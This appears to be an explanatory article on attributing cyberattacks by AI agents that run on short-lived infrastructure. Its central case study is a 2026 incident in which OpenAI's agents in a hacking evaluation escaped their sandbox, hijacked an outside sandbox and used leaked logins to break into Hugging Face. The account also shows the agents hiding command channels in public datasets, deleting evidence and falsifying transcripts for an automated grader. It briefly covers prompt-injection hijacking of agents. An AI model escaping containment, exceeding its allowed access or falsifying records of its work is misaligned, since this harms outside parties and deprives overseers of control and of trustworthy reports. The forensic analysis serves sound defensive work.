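# Attributing attacks carried out by autonomous AI agents on disposable infrastructure

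## What it means to attribute an attack by AI agents

In computer security, attribution means establishing who is responsible for an attack. For most of the field's history, that was a person at a keyboard, often connecting through a chain of other people's computers, which investigators traced back. Since 2025, some intrusions have run mostly without a person at the keyboard. Software built around a language model plans the attack, runs the commands and adjusts to what it finds. It can work from rented or hijacked computers that exist for a few minutes each. The victim can still see much of what happened, but it is harder to work out who sent the software and on whose behalf. A government needs to know both if it hopes to deter such attacks by threatening punishment.

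An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, planning and acting without a person directing each step. If it is told to break into a web server, for example, it scans the server, reads the result and picks its next command. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. A harness for security testing might include a network scanner, a command line and a file of notes that the model can reread. Command and control is the channel through which an attacker sends orders to compromised machines and gets results back, such as a public web page that a hijacked laptop checks every hour for instructions. Disposable infrastructure means computers and connections that an attacker uses for minutes or days and then abandons, such as a cloud server rented for a single scan. It includes virtual machines, containers and sandboxes (simulated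 or sealed-off computers that software can create in seconds), as well as tunnels and relays that pass on traffic from somewhere else. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, describes an intrusion that involved all of these, in which an agent framework, apparently built on a security-research harness, operated through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes and kept moving its command and control between public services.

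### Four levels of attribution

People use the word attribution for several different findings. In 2003, David Wheeler and Gregory Larson defined it as "determining the identity or location of an attacker or an attacker's intermediary", a definition quoted in DomainTools' *Conceptualizing a Continuum of Cyber Threat Attribution*. This definition is loose, because the identity can be a person's name, an account or an alias, and the location can be just an IP address. Clark and Landau, in *Untangling Attribution* (2010), argued that "the attribution problem" is really several problems, since an answer may identify the owner of a machine, its physical location or the individual who acted. Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016), distinguished between attributing an intrusion to a machine, to the person who initiated it, and to the party ultimately responsible for it.

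Attacks by agents call for one more level, the account, because an account is often the only thing a cloud or AI company can connect to an agent's activity. The four levels are then machine, account, operator and sponsor.

Lin's worked example shows how much they can differ. Someone attacks a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84 and has nothing to do with the attack. George broke into Karen's computer from a machine in Greece. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The group's head, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior operative in Russia's security service, the FSB. Two weeks before the attack, Ivan told Sergey over dinner that he was having problems with some activity at a Defense Department facility in San Francisco, but they did not talk about hacking.

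| Level | What an answer names | Lin's scenario | An attack by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | The computer the attack came from | Karen's computer, then the one in Greece | A cloud sandbox that existed for ten minutes |
| Account | The login or customer record behind the activity | Karen's internet subscription; the login used in Greece | A customer account at a cloud company or a model provider |
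| Operator | The person or organisation that deployed the attack | George | Whoever set up the agent and gave it its task |
| Sponsor | The state or other body the operator acted for, if any | Sergey's group, Russia, or nobody | An intelligence service, a gang, or nobody |

An answer at one level does not supply the next. Suppose investigators trace the attack to the computer in Greece and find that it belongs to George. Someone else could have been using it. Lin compares this to identifying the owner of a car that has killed a pedestrian, which does not establish who was driving. The owner of an account used in an attack may not be the attacker either, because logins get stolen. According to OpenAI, the agents that broke into Hugging Face used credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet, so an investigator who took the account holder for the attacker would have accused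 a bystander.

Deciding who sponsored an attack, once the operator is known, takes a legal and political judgement about what counts as responsibility, which forensics cannot settle. Even if George confessed, somebody would still have to decide whether to blame Greece (where he was), China (his citizenship), the crime group or Russia, and Lin thinks a plausible case exists for each. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates the attribution of autonomous cyber weapons into technical, operational and command levels, each needing its own proof. It rates the technical evidence about Stuxnet, the worm that hit Iran's nuclear programme, as strong, but no public record names the unit or commander who authorised it.

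Investigators don't have to establish the levels in order, though, and can be surer of the sponsor than of the individuals. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant reported on a group of hackers it called APT1. Mandiant traced machines to blocks of IP addresses in Shanghai and profiled several individuals from the email addresses and registrations they had used, but it was far from sure of their real names. It still asserted with high confidence that the group belonged to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, because the mission, location, resources and choice of victims all matched.

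Agents change what the operator level means. Lin wrote of the person "pressing the keys", and some of the best evidence about that person came from their being at the keyboard. Someone's typing rhythm can be distinctive enough to identify them, and an investigator who broke into the computer in Greece might photograph George through its camera. An agent has no typing rhythm or face. Lin mentioned in passing that the perpetrator might be a program that someone had set to run autonomously. In that case the operator is whoever set it running, possibly days earlier and from somewhere else.

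### What each level is good for

How far beyond the machine an investigator must trace an attack depends on what the attribution is for. Identifying the machine is enough to stop an attack in progress. In Clark and Landau's example, thousands of hijacked computers flood a victim with traffic, and the victim needs only enough of their addresses to bring the flood down to a manageable size. Mistakes do little harm, since an innocent owner whose machine the victim blocks for a few minutes just can't reach one website. But Lin adds that blocking may work only for a while if the attacker has other machines, as an attacker on disposable infrastructure always does.

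That makes finding the account more valuable than it used to be. A company that finds the account behind an agent can throttle or suspend the account, or preserve its records, before anyone knows who owns it. Whether this stops the attacker or only delays them until they open another account depends on how hard accounts are to get.

Prosecution requires a person to charge, and it can be slow. Police may work for years to identify and arrest someone. Retaliation between states requires identifying the sponsor. Lin argues that punishing George, the operator, does little to deter whoever sent him, since anyone with enough skill "can be hired, persuaded, or amused enough to press the right keys". If software now does most of the skilled work, the operator becomes even easier to replace, and identifying the sponsor matters even more.

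### Two chains of evidence

Investigators of an ordinary intrusion mainly follow the infrastructure chain, starting from the victim's logs, which record connections and commands. The logs include the IP address of the last machine in the attacker's path. Clark and Landau explain that attackers can forge this address only in a narrow range of attacks, because an intruder who wants a reply has to give an address the reply can reach. The address is therefore usually genuine, but it seldom belongs to the attacker.

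Public registries show which internet provider or cloud company holds the address, and a subpoena may get the customer's name. The subpoena can fail if the provider kept its record of who used the address for only a short time, or if it puts many customers behind one shared address. If the machine turns out to be a relay like Karen's, investigators have to gain access to it, find the address of the next machine and begin again, and they may need another country's permission if the machine is there. Clark and Landau considered attacks that hop from machine to machine across borders the hardest of all to deter, partly for this reason. When the attacker has rented computers instead of hijacking them, investigators trace the attack to a cloud account, then to the payment behind it, and with luck to a person.

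An agent leaves a second trail, the model chain, because each decision it makes comes from a call to a language model. Where a company hosts that model, the call reaches the company under a customer account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gave the name "agent attribution" to the task of tracing an agent's visible behaviour to the operator who deployed it. The paper explains that this is difficult because the victim and the model provider each hold half of the evidence. The victim sees the agent's actions and network traffic, but nothing that identifies the provider or the customer. The provider can see the model's inputs and outputs, their timing and the account used, but not what the agent then did. Connecting the two halves therefore depends on cooperation between organisations that may never have dealt with each other.

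The scheme Chocron and colleagues propose also depends on there being a provider, so it doesn't cover agents that run on the operator's own hardware. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, point out that no provider can monitor an attacker who privately runs an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the files so that anyone can run it. Such models are no longer obviously weak at hacking. In April 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.1 outscored Claude 4.6 on CyberGym, a test of vulnerability analysis. An operator can also split an attack between providers. Whoever attacked Mexican government bodies used both Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so each company saw only part of the attack.

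Chocron and colleagues reply that capable attackers use hosted models anyway, because these are easy to get and perform best. They cite the Mexican case and a 2025 espionage campaign that ran on Claude Code. This is a reasonable description of the known cases, but it is weaker evidence about attackers in general. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign as the model's provider, and a similar campaign on a private model would have had no provider to detect it.

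Both chains lead to an account, one at a cloud company and the other at a model provider. Investigators then have to work out, as in older cases, whether the name on the account is real, who paid, and whether someone stole the login. If both chains survive, investigators can check one against the other.

### Who stands behind the agent

Behind the account there may be someone who intended the attack, someone who did not, or someone whose agent a stranger has taken over.

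In a directed attack, a state or a criminal deploys the agent on purpose. One example is the espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. All four levels apply, much as they did to George.

In a loss of control, an honest operator's agent does harm that the operator never wanted. Chocron and colleagues give a mild example, a badly configured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service with requests. The intrusion at Hugging Face was a severe case, carried out by OpenAI's agents while the company was testing their hacking ability in what it believed was a sealed environment. A loss of control has an operator but no sponsor, and treating it as a hostile act would be a mistake. However, a guilty operator can now falsely claim a loss of control. Lin discusses an older version of this excuse, in which a state whose warship has fired a missile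 blames a rogue captain. By convention states answer for their armed forces, so that state must prove the claim, for instance by letting the other side question the crew or read the ship's message traffic. Lin finds it unclear how such conventions apply to cyber incidents, and the use of AI agents does not resolve that uncertainty.

In a hijacking, the attacker takes control of an agent that someone else deployed, often by planting instructions in material the agent will read. The AI Now Institute demonstrated this on popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. When a user asks the agent to check outside code for security problems, text planted in that code leads it to run the attacker's program on the user's system. Criminals did something similar in the s1ngularity attack of 2025. As Mittelsteadt and colleagues recount, they took over their targets' agents and used them to manage the theft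 of data.

Chocron and colleagues class hijackings with accidents, since in both the operator is innocent and has no reason to evade tracing. This makes sense for finding the account, which is their purpose, but not for assigning blame, because a hijacking, unlike an accident, has a hidden culprit. The owner of a hijacked agent is in Karen's position. Both chains can work perfectly and still end at the wrong person, and investigators then have to start over from the planted text and find out who wrote it.

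The victim may not be able to tell these cases apart from its logs. When Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems on 16 July 2026, it referred to an attacker and reported the matter to the police, but it did not yet know which model was involved.

### Can it be done, and does it matter for deterrence?

Whether investigators can attribute such attacks depends partly on how many there are. Chocron and colleagues argue that existing methods are good enough for a single incident, because investigators can combine platform records, payment trails and legal orders, and human attackers pose the same difficulty anyway. They expect these methods to fail at scale, because agents can generate incidents faster than people can investigate them one by one. As an analogy, they cite reports of software vulnerabilities, which rose 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. NIST, the US agency that catalogues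 them, fell further behind even though it processed more than ever. This shows a manual process failing under volume, but cataloguing flaws is a much more uniform job than tracing intruders. Mittelsteadt and colleagues are less confident about single incidents. They list "who is responsible, and under whose authority is this agent acting?" among the questions that current detection methods are poorly equipped to answer.

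The other question is whether weak attribution undermines deterrence. It matters for deterrence by punishment, which requires identifying the attacker, but not for deterrence by denial, which discourages attacks by making them unlikely to succeed. Clark and Landau write that retaliation requires knowing "with full certainty" who the attackers are. By that standard, agents on disposable infrastructure could greatly weaken deterrence just by adding doubt. Lin holds that every attribution carries some doubt, but that attackers cannot be sure of staying hidden either, and that this risk makes deterrence possible. If he is right, the effect of AI agents on deterrence depends on how much safer they make attackers feel, which may differ a good deal from how often investigators fail.

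## How the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was traced to OpenAI

The intrusion at Hugging Face is the best-documented attack by AI agents so far, because both Hugging Face and OpenAI, whose agents carried it out, have published detailed accounts. On 20 July 2026, nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems, the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had announced the breach four days earlier without knowing who was behind it.

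The agents were taking a test that OpenAI used to measure the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives an agent software with a known weakness to exploit. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards so that the results would reflect their full ability. The agents got out of their supposedly sealed environment through Artifactory, a server that OpenAI provided for installing software packages. They then looked for material about the benchmark, some of which Hugging Face hosts.

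| Date (2026) | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Staff trace an alert to the evaluation and let it continue |
| 5 July | | Staff find that agents control Artifactory, and take it offline |
| 7 July | | Hacking evaluations resume |
| 9 July | Earliest agent action that Hugging Face later recovers | Agents take over an outside sandbox |
| 11 July | Agents get into production systems | |
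| 13 July | Last recovered action | |
| 16 July | Announces the breach | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affects its data |
| 19 July | | An alert about a different attack starts an investigation |
| 20 July | Compares evidence with OpenAI | Compares evidence with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Tells the public that its models did it |

### What Hugging Face could see

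Hugging Face caught the attack with a system that uses a language model to sort through security alerts, but it could have caught it sooner. The IT firm noze notes in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* that several layers of monitoring had produced alerts, but nobody connected them during the attack. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed. They began in the early hours of 9 July, and 7,677 of them fell on 11 July alone. The last came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut the agents' network access.

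By 16 July Hugging Face knew a good deal about how the attacker worked but almost nothing about who it was. It did not know whether the agents ran on an open-weight model or on a hosted model whose safeguards someone had defeated, so it could not tell whether any model provider had records of them. The report the police received therefore gave them no obvious company to question.

The command and control channel did not help trace the attack, because the agents never set up a server of their own. According to noze, they used more than a hundred single-use addresses on a request-capture service (a web tool that records whatever is sent to it), along with paste sites and public datasets on Hugging Face's own platform. OpenAI says that in one of these channels, a small program on the compromised machines fetched a file of commands from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds, ran any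 new ones, and uploaded the results to the same dataset. That traffic therefore ran between Hugging Face's machines and its own website. Other traffic went to ordinary web services with many legitimate users, which few companies would think to block.

The accounts were just as unhelpful for tracing the attack, because they all belonged to bystanders. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and shared them with the others. The agents also used a login from an archive of leaked text to store stolen data and attack tools in an account on another platform, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". In updates to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) counted four such accounts on four services, one of which the agents used as a relay and another for storage.

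### Reading the attacker's log

The most useful evidence came from the sandbox that the agents used as their base. It ran on Modal, a cloud computing company, where a customer had put a testing application online. Akshat Bubna, Modal's technology chief, told Reuters that the customer had left the application open for anyone on the internet to run code in (quoted in Willison (2026)). Modal's own platform was not compromised.

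Hugging Face staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox within days, while they were working to stop the intrusion, according to the summary of the company's reconstruction reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The logs recorded the intrusion from the agents' side, including the commands they ran.

Hugging Face then matched those commands with its own records, mainly from its API and the machines that process datasets. A command in the sandbox log and an unusual request in Hugging Face's log probably belong together if the request arrived in the same minute the command was sent. Matching them gave the company both the instruction and the effect of each action. It grouped the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters.

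Much of the material was unreadable at first because the agents had cut it into pieces, compressed it and scrambled it with a key. Hugging Face's ordinary search of its logs found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys, according to noze. The company found the rest after it worked out the scrambling key. A defender who stops at the ordinary search underestimates what the attacker took and has fewer credentials to compare with anyone else's, which makes the attack harder to attribute.

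The analysis was too much to do by hand in a few days, so Hugging Face first tried hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained many real attack commands. noze names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, and estimated that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model itself also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

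Hugging Face's full reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, treats the attacker as one agent. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research later examined OpenAI's records on its premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The agents looked like a single intruder from the outside because they shared credentials, tools and a base. This did not affect the attribution here because they all had the same operator. But analysts often assume that shared infrastructure means a shared attacker, so they could be misled if agents belonging to different people passed stolen logins to one another.

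The log did contain a hint about the motive. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related benchmark. Someone who steals the answers to a hacking test is probably taking or giving the test, which would have narrowed the search to AI companies and researchers. But a criminal might want a collection of working attacks for other reasons.

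### What OpenAI had in its own records

OpenAI had a warning two weeks before the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a check of machine after machine for ways in, on OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were leaving each other messages on Artifactory and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

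On 4 July the agents overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. The next day, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control, so they took the server offline, rebuilt it and revoked the logins the agents had been sharing. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time that the agents had built a message board, or why it mattered. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July the agents had reached the internet and started a new message board.

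The new board held an almost complete record of the attack. Wijk and colleagues count more than 70,000 messages and files from roughly 1,200 agents up to 13 July, and estimate that by the afternoon of 11 July about 60 per cent of the traffic concerned Hugging Face. The board was on a server inside OpenAI, but nobody there was reading it while Hugging Face was trying to work out who had attacked it. OpenAI says that a monitoring system it has since deployed, which checks the reasoning that models write down as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI is judging in hindsight, but its claim is easy to believe because the agents discussed the attack so openly.

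OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had touched its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI's later written report gives 17 July. Neither company suspected at the time that OpenAI was responsible for the attack.

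An alert about a different attack led to the source of the Hugging Face intrusion. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the monitoring tool detected unusual activity under Artifactory's accounts. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says this attack had no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Staff began shutting down the evaluation that afternoon. While investigating how agents had taken control of Artifactory, they found a file that the agents had stored publicly on Organization 1 and used it to identify the agents' storage account.

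On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from that account. They contacted Hugging Face again, this time to have the credentials replaced, and it replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. None of this was public yet. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published the same day, reported only that an AI agent framework was responsible.

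### How strong the matches were

Three things appeared in both investigations, and OpenAI sets them out in the order in which they came up.

The first was the pair of stolen credentials, which was suggestive but not conclusive because the agents had left some of what they stole in public places, where someone else could have picked it up. OpenAI concluded only that the companies might be looking at the same incident.

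Hugging Face then reported finding the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its evidence. This is harder to explain without a connection to OpenAI, because the server was for internal use and an unconnected attacker would have had little reason to know its name, let alone use it while attacking another company. Someone trying to frame OpenAI could have planted the hostname, but would have needed to learn it first.

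Hugging Face had also come across the same account on Organization 1. The account's login had leaked, so an attacker's use of it would not identify anyone. But between 9 and 13 July the agents had used it to store material from the attacks on both Hugging Face and Artifactory, which linked the two attacks to the same attacker. Anyone trying to frame OpenAI would now have had to plant evidence in two companies' systems and in an account on a third, and nothing suggests that anyone did.

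OpenAI used these matches to decide where to look in its own records. There, the message board and the agents' transcripts, which include their reasoning, confirm that the agents joined the attack. Since OpenAI was both the operator and the model provider, nobody had to connect an anonymous customer's account to the agents' behaviour, which is the difficult step in the scheme that Chocron and colleagues propose.

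### Who else has checked

Hugging Face and OpenAI agree about what happened, but their accounts are not fully independent, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's reconstruction. The accounts also differ in places. According to noze, Hugging Face concluded from the sandbox's log that the agents were running commands there with full control from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's first confirmed instance is at 11:34. Each company could probably see only part of the activity. The seven-hour gap doesn't affect the attribution here, though it might if investigators were matching two sets of logs by timing alone.

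Wijk and colleagues came closest to checking OpenAI's side independently. They spent six days on its premises, took no payment beyond free use of its models, and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI decided which period they could examine and could redact what they published, and its own investigation was outside the scope of their review. Their work is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the account of how the companies discovered this depends on the companies' own statements.

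The researchers also found that the agents expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and had looked for ways to falsify them. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated, an agent had managed in places to make it appear that it had run one command when it had run another. All the examples they saw were minor. Still, an operator's logs ought to be the best evidence of what its agents did, and the agents had tampered with some of them. Hugging Face's logs are a useful check because falsifying the transcripts did not change what arrived at Hugging Face.

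The only evidence from outside the two companies appeared in September. Three people at the start-up Parse had learned that OpenAI's agents tried to use their product in June, and they looked for other traces. They found links on a public link-shortening service, each containing a fragment of code and the address of the next fragment. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how they and their colleagues decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack material from these chains. One chain contained a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network, and another referred to OpenAI's Artifactory. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own evidence but had not known about this list of links, which had been public for over two months.

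This is good corroboration and suggests that agents can leave many traces even when each machine they use is temporary. It doesn't show that outsiders could have identified OpenAI in July, because the Parse team already knew whose agents they were looking for and how an Artifactory server was involved.

Even with all these records, people disagree about why the agents did it. Hugging Face inferred that they were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI said much the same. After reading the agents' messages, Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted information about how the automated scorer worked. The agents' behaviour during the intrusion would not have settled the question either, because a careful human intruder might have done the same things. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on the reconstruction at Hugging Face, as saying that every destructive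 cloud command the agents issued was set to simulate the action without carrying it out. But Swarm traces found that an agent had labelled server resources and credentials "LOOT", and that agents had tried to delete evidence of their work.

### If OpenAI had not got in touch

Without OpenAI's call on 20 July, Hugging Face might still have traced the intrusion to OpenAI. It had the Artifactory hostname, the account on Organization 1 and the sandbox logs. Hostnames often include their owner's domain name, so this one may have contained OpenAI's. Police could also have asked Modal and Organization 1 for connection records, if those companies had kept them, but that would have taken longer and the records might have led only to another relay.

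A hostile operator who read Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July would have had four days to empty the storage account and delete the message board and transcripts, and would not have asked Hugging Face to replace the stolen credentials. The credential match became known only because OpenAI shared its half of the evidence. OpenAI might not have found that half if its agents had not attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, so a company that never checks what its agents have done can be as hard to trace as one that hides it.

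In one way, this intrusion was harder to trace than a deliberate attack. Governments sometimes identify attackers by intercepting their conversations or recruiting someone who knows about the plan. Nobody at OpenAI had planned to attack Hugging Face, so until 19 July there were no orders to intercept and nobody to recruit.

Schneier asked his readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and thought that this would have been an international crisis. The same hostname and storage account would then have looked like evidence of a hostile act. The company could have truthfully said that a test had got out of control, but it would have had to prove this, like the state that blames a rogue captain in Lin's example. OpenAI went some way towards proving its own account by letting outside researchers read its agents' transcripts. A Chinese laboratory would probably not have been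 free to open its logs to American investigators, and they would probably not have trusted logs that the agents had partly falsified.

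## How short-lived infrastructure removes evidence

Hugging Face's investigation relied heavily on one sandbox whose logs still existed when its staff looked for them, but investigators can't count on that. When an attacker abandons a computer, the victim's own logs remain intact and still contain its address, but other evidence about the computer starts to disappear. Its memory and disk are usually lost first. The records of who was using it are lost later, when the company that holds them deletes them.

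### Who holds the records

Each kind of disposable infrastructure leaves its records with a different company.

| Kind | What the victim sees | Record elsewhere | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented virtual machine | An address at a hosting company | Customer account, payments, logins | Hosting company |
| Serverless function | Addresses that many customers share | The account that ran the code, and when | Cloud company |
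| Code sandbox | An address at a sandbox company | Customer account, and perhaps the commands run | Sandbox company or its customer |
| Tunnel | An address at a tunnel company | Account, and the address of the hidden computer behind it | Tunnel company |
| Residential proxy | A household's address | Which customer was using that household's connection | Proxy seller |
| Relay network | A hijacked router, often in the victim's own region | Traffic between the routers and their control servers | Internet carriers, hosting companies |
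| Public service used as a message drop | Ordinary traffic to a well-known website | The account that posted the messages | The website |

Rented virtual machines tend to leave the fullest record, because somebody had to open an account and pay. They can also last a while. Lumen (2026), a US telecoms company that monitors traffic on its part of the internet's backbone, found that the servers controlling DanaBot, a criminal data-stealing program, lasted more than a month on average. But the customer record can name a victim instead of the attacker. SystemBC, a criminal network, consists mainly of badly maintained rented servers that its operators have hijacked, about 1,500 on an average day.

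A serverless function is a small program that a cloud company runs on request, on whatever machine is free, so the customer never has their own computer. A sandbox lasts a little longer but also closes when its task is finished. Here too, the account may belong to a bystander. For example, OpenAI's agents took over a stranger's sandbox and used it as what Elastic, a search and security company, calls an external launchpad.

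A short-lived server is not suspicious in itself, and a defender who treated every short-lived address as an attacker's would be wrong most of the time. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked language-model servers that people had left open to the internet, mostly through carelessness. Of 152,137 addresses, 26.4 per cent appeared on a single day, and the median address lasted five days.

Residential proxies are home internet connections that a company rents out, often without the household knowing. The traffic may pass through a compromised router or a phone app that shares its owner's bandwidth. GreyNoise (2026), which runs sensors that attract attacks, recorded 4 billion malicious sessions over 90 days, and 39 per cent of the source addresses were home connections. Only 0.1 per cent of sessions from home connections carried an exploit, against 1 per cent from hosting companies. GreyNoise infers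 that attackers scout through home connections and attack from data centres. If so, the address used for the attack is more likely than those used for scouting to lead to a company with a customer record.

Relay networks put the most distance between attacker and victim. *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and 15 partner agencies, describes the usual layout. The attacker's traffic enters at one device, passes through several more and leaves through an exit device near the target. Most of these devices are routers in homes and small offices, often so old that the manufacturer no longer updates them.

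Even an investigator who obtains one of the routers may find nothing on it. In 2024 Lumen described Raptor Train, a Chinese relay network that had taken in more than 200,000 devices over four years. Its malware deleted itself from disk and ran only in memory, and most copies could not survive a restart. Team Cymru's *An Introduction to Operational Relay Box (ORB) Networks* adds that scattering the devices around the world makes it harder to collect evidence from them. But this scattering can also expose a network, because a router in a Norwegian home has little reason to exchange traffic with a similar one in Kenya. Only someone who can see that traffic would notice, so internet carriers often hold the useful records for relay networks.

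When an attacker passes messages through a public website, the record of them stays with that website. Hugging Face was unusual because it was both the victim and the host of some of the messages, so it could search that part of the record without asking anyone else.

### Why indicators go stale

An indicator is a trace of an attack, such as an IP address, a domain name or the fingerprint of a malicious file. Security teams share lists of indicators to block attackers and to recognise groups they have seen before. Both uses depend on an address staying with the same attacker for a while.

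Mandiant argued in May 2024 that relay networks were breaking this assumption. According to Computer Weekly, it found that an IP address could stay in a network for as little as 31 days, and that the Chinese contractors who built these networks seemed to compete on what share of a network they could replace each month. Mandiant called the result "IOC extinction", where IOC means indicator of compromise. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Rely on Covert Proxy Networks to Evade Detection* reports that Mandiant had moderate confidence that the aim was to raise defenders' costs and complicate attribution.

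Shared infrastructure hinders attribution as much as rapid turnover does. CyberScoop noted that contractors run the networks and that several hacking campaigns linked to the Chinese government use them, so even a fresh address may not be enough to tell which group sent the traffic. Two years later, the NCSC and its partners believed that most hackers linked to China were working this way. According to Lumen, the Russian group Secret Blizzard worked through control servers that Iranian and Pakistani hackers had set up, so an analyst relying on the address alone would have blamed the wrong country.

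In Dark Reading's *Chinese 'ORB' Networks Conceal APTs, Render Static IoCs Irrelevant*, Mandiant advised rethinking how to counter groups that hire infrastructure as a service. The NCSC now suggests that organisations able to do so track each relay network as an adversary in its own right. This helps with blocking but does not identify which customer of the network carried out a given attack.

Newer measurements of commercial proxies show much faster turnover than 31 days. *The Residential Proxy Problem*, by Martins and Donnini of IPinfo, covers 170 million addresses that the company found in January 2026 by subscribing to proxy services and connecting through them. The average address was visible for 4.56 days out of 90, and 60 per cent appeared only once. Addresses in the newer, far more plentiful IPv6 format lasted 1.29 days on average. GreyNoise reports that 78 per cent of home addresses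 in its data appeared at most twice and 89.7 per cent vanished within a month.

These figures probably overstate the turnover somewhat. An address that a sensor records only once may still be attacking somebody else, and both companies sell alternatives to traditional blocklists. Some hijacked devices also stay active much longer. Lumen found that about 40 per cent of those in NSOCKS, a criminal proxy service, were active for a month or more. It also found that nearly all of SystemBC's servers ended up on blocklists because their activity was so conspicuous, though this didn't much bother its operators, who could always hijack more.

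Replacing infrastructure quickly helps whoever is trying to avoid a blocklist. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) studied a tool that gets people past censorship by relaying their traffic through proxies. The censor trying to block those proxies is in the same position as a company trying to block an attacker. When the proxies were replaced faster, users needed significantly fewer tries to find an unblocked one.

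An address that is reused makes attribution harder than one that goes out of use. Martins and Donnini point out that an attacker may use an address at 3 pm and its owner may be streaming films over it by 6 pm. An investigator therefore needs the exact time of the attack as well as the address. Even then, the investigator may not know which company to ask, because 46 per cent of the addresses were on sale through more than one proxy provider.

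### Twelve calls from eleven addresses

An intrusion on 10 May 2026 shows that an IP address can be of little use to a defender even during the attack. Michael Clark (2026) describes it in *AI agent at the wheel* for the cloud security firm Sysdig, which recorded the commands. The attacker broke into a marimo notebook, a tool for writing and running Python code, which was open to the internet and had a known flaw. The attacker found two sets of cloud credentials on that machine, used them to fetch a login key from Amazon's cloud, and then used the key on another server to copy an internal database.

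Clark concludes that an AI agent ran everything after the break-in, choosing each command as it went. The requests to Amazon went through Cloudflare Workers, a serverless platform. Twelve requests arrived from eleven addresses in 22 seconds, so no address made more than two. An alarm that counts requests per address would probably not have gone off. The agent then opened eight sessions on the second server from six addresses and copied the database in under two minutes.

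All eight sessions used the same login key, so a defender who sorted the log by key would have seen one very active visitor, while a list of addresses showed six less active ones. But the key belonged to the victim, so it links the sessions to one another without identifying who was behind them.

Spreading the calls across eleven addresses did not make the operator much harder to trace, because all of them belonged to Cloudflare. An investigator could have asked Cloudflare, the one company that could know which account ran the functions. The address used for the original break-in was another lead. It belonged to a network in Indonesia, and the attacker used it both times they connected to the notebook. Clark's report does not name an operator.

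### How likely a chain is to survive

Suppose that a victim takes D days to notice an attack, and that investigators take another Q days to get a company to preserve its record of it. The company deletes such records after R days, its retention period. The record survives only if

D + Q < R.

Delays add up along a chain of companies, because investigators often can't tell whom to ask next until the previous one has answered. Suppose three companies each keep logs for 30 days, the victim notices the attack on day 5, and each request takes 10 days. Investigators would secure the first company's record on day 15 and the second's on day 25. They would reach the third on day 35, five days after it deleted its record.

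Detection alone can take up most of the time before evidence is lost. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) found that attack domains had existed for a median of 60 days before a security tool first flagged them, and that a tenth had existed for more than 403 days. Attackers may register domains long before using them, so these figures can overstate how long the attacks went unnoticed.

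Nobody can know in advance which records will survive, so it helps to think in probabilities. If the links in a chain survive or fail independently, the chain survives with the product of their probabilities. In another invented example, an investigation needs five records. Four of them each have a 0.9 chance of surviving, and the fifth, the connection log of a relay, has a chance of 0.2:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.13

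The total is low mainly because of the weak link. Making one of the strong links certain would raise the total only to 0.15, while doubling the weak one to 0.4 would raise it to 0.26.

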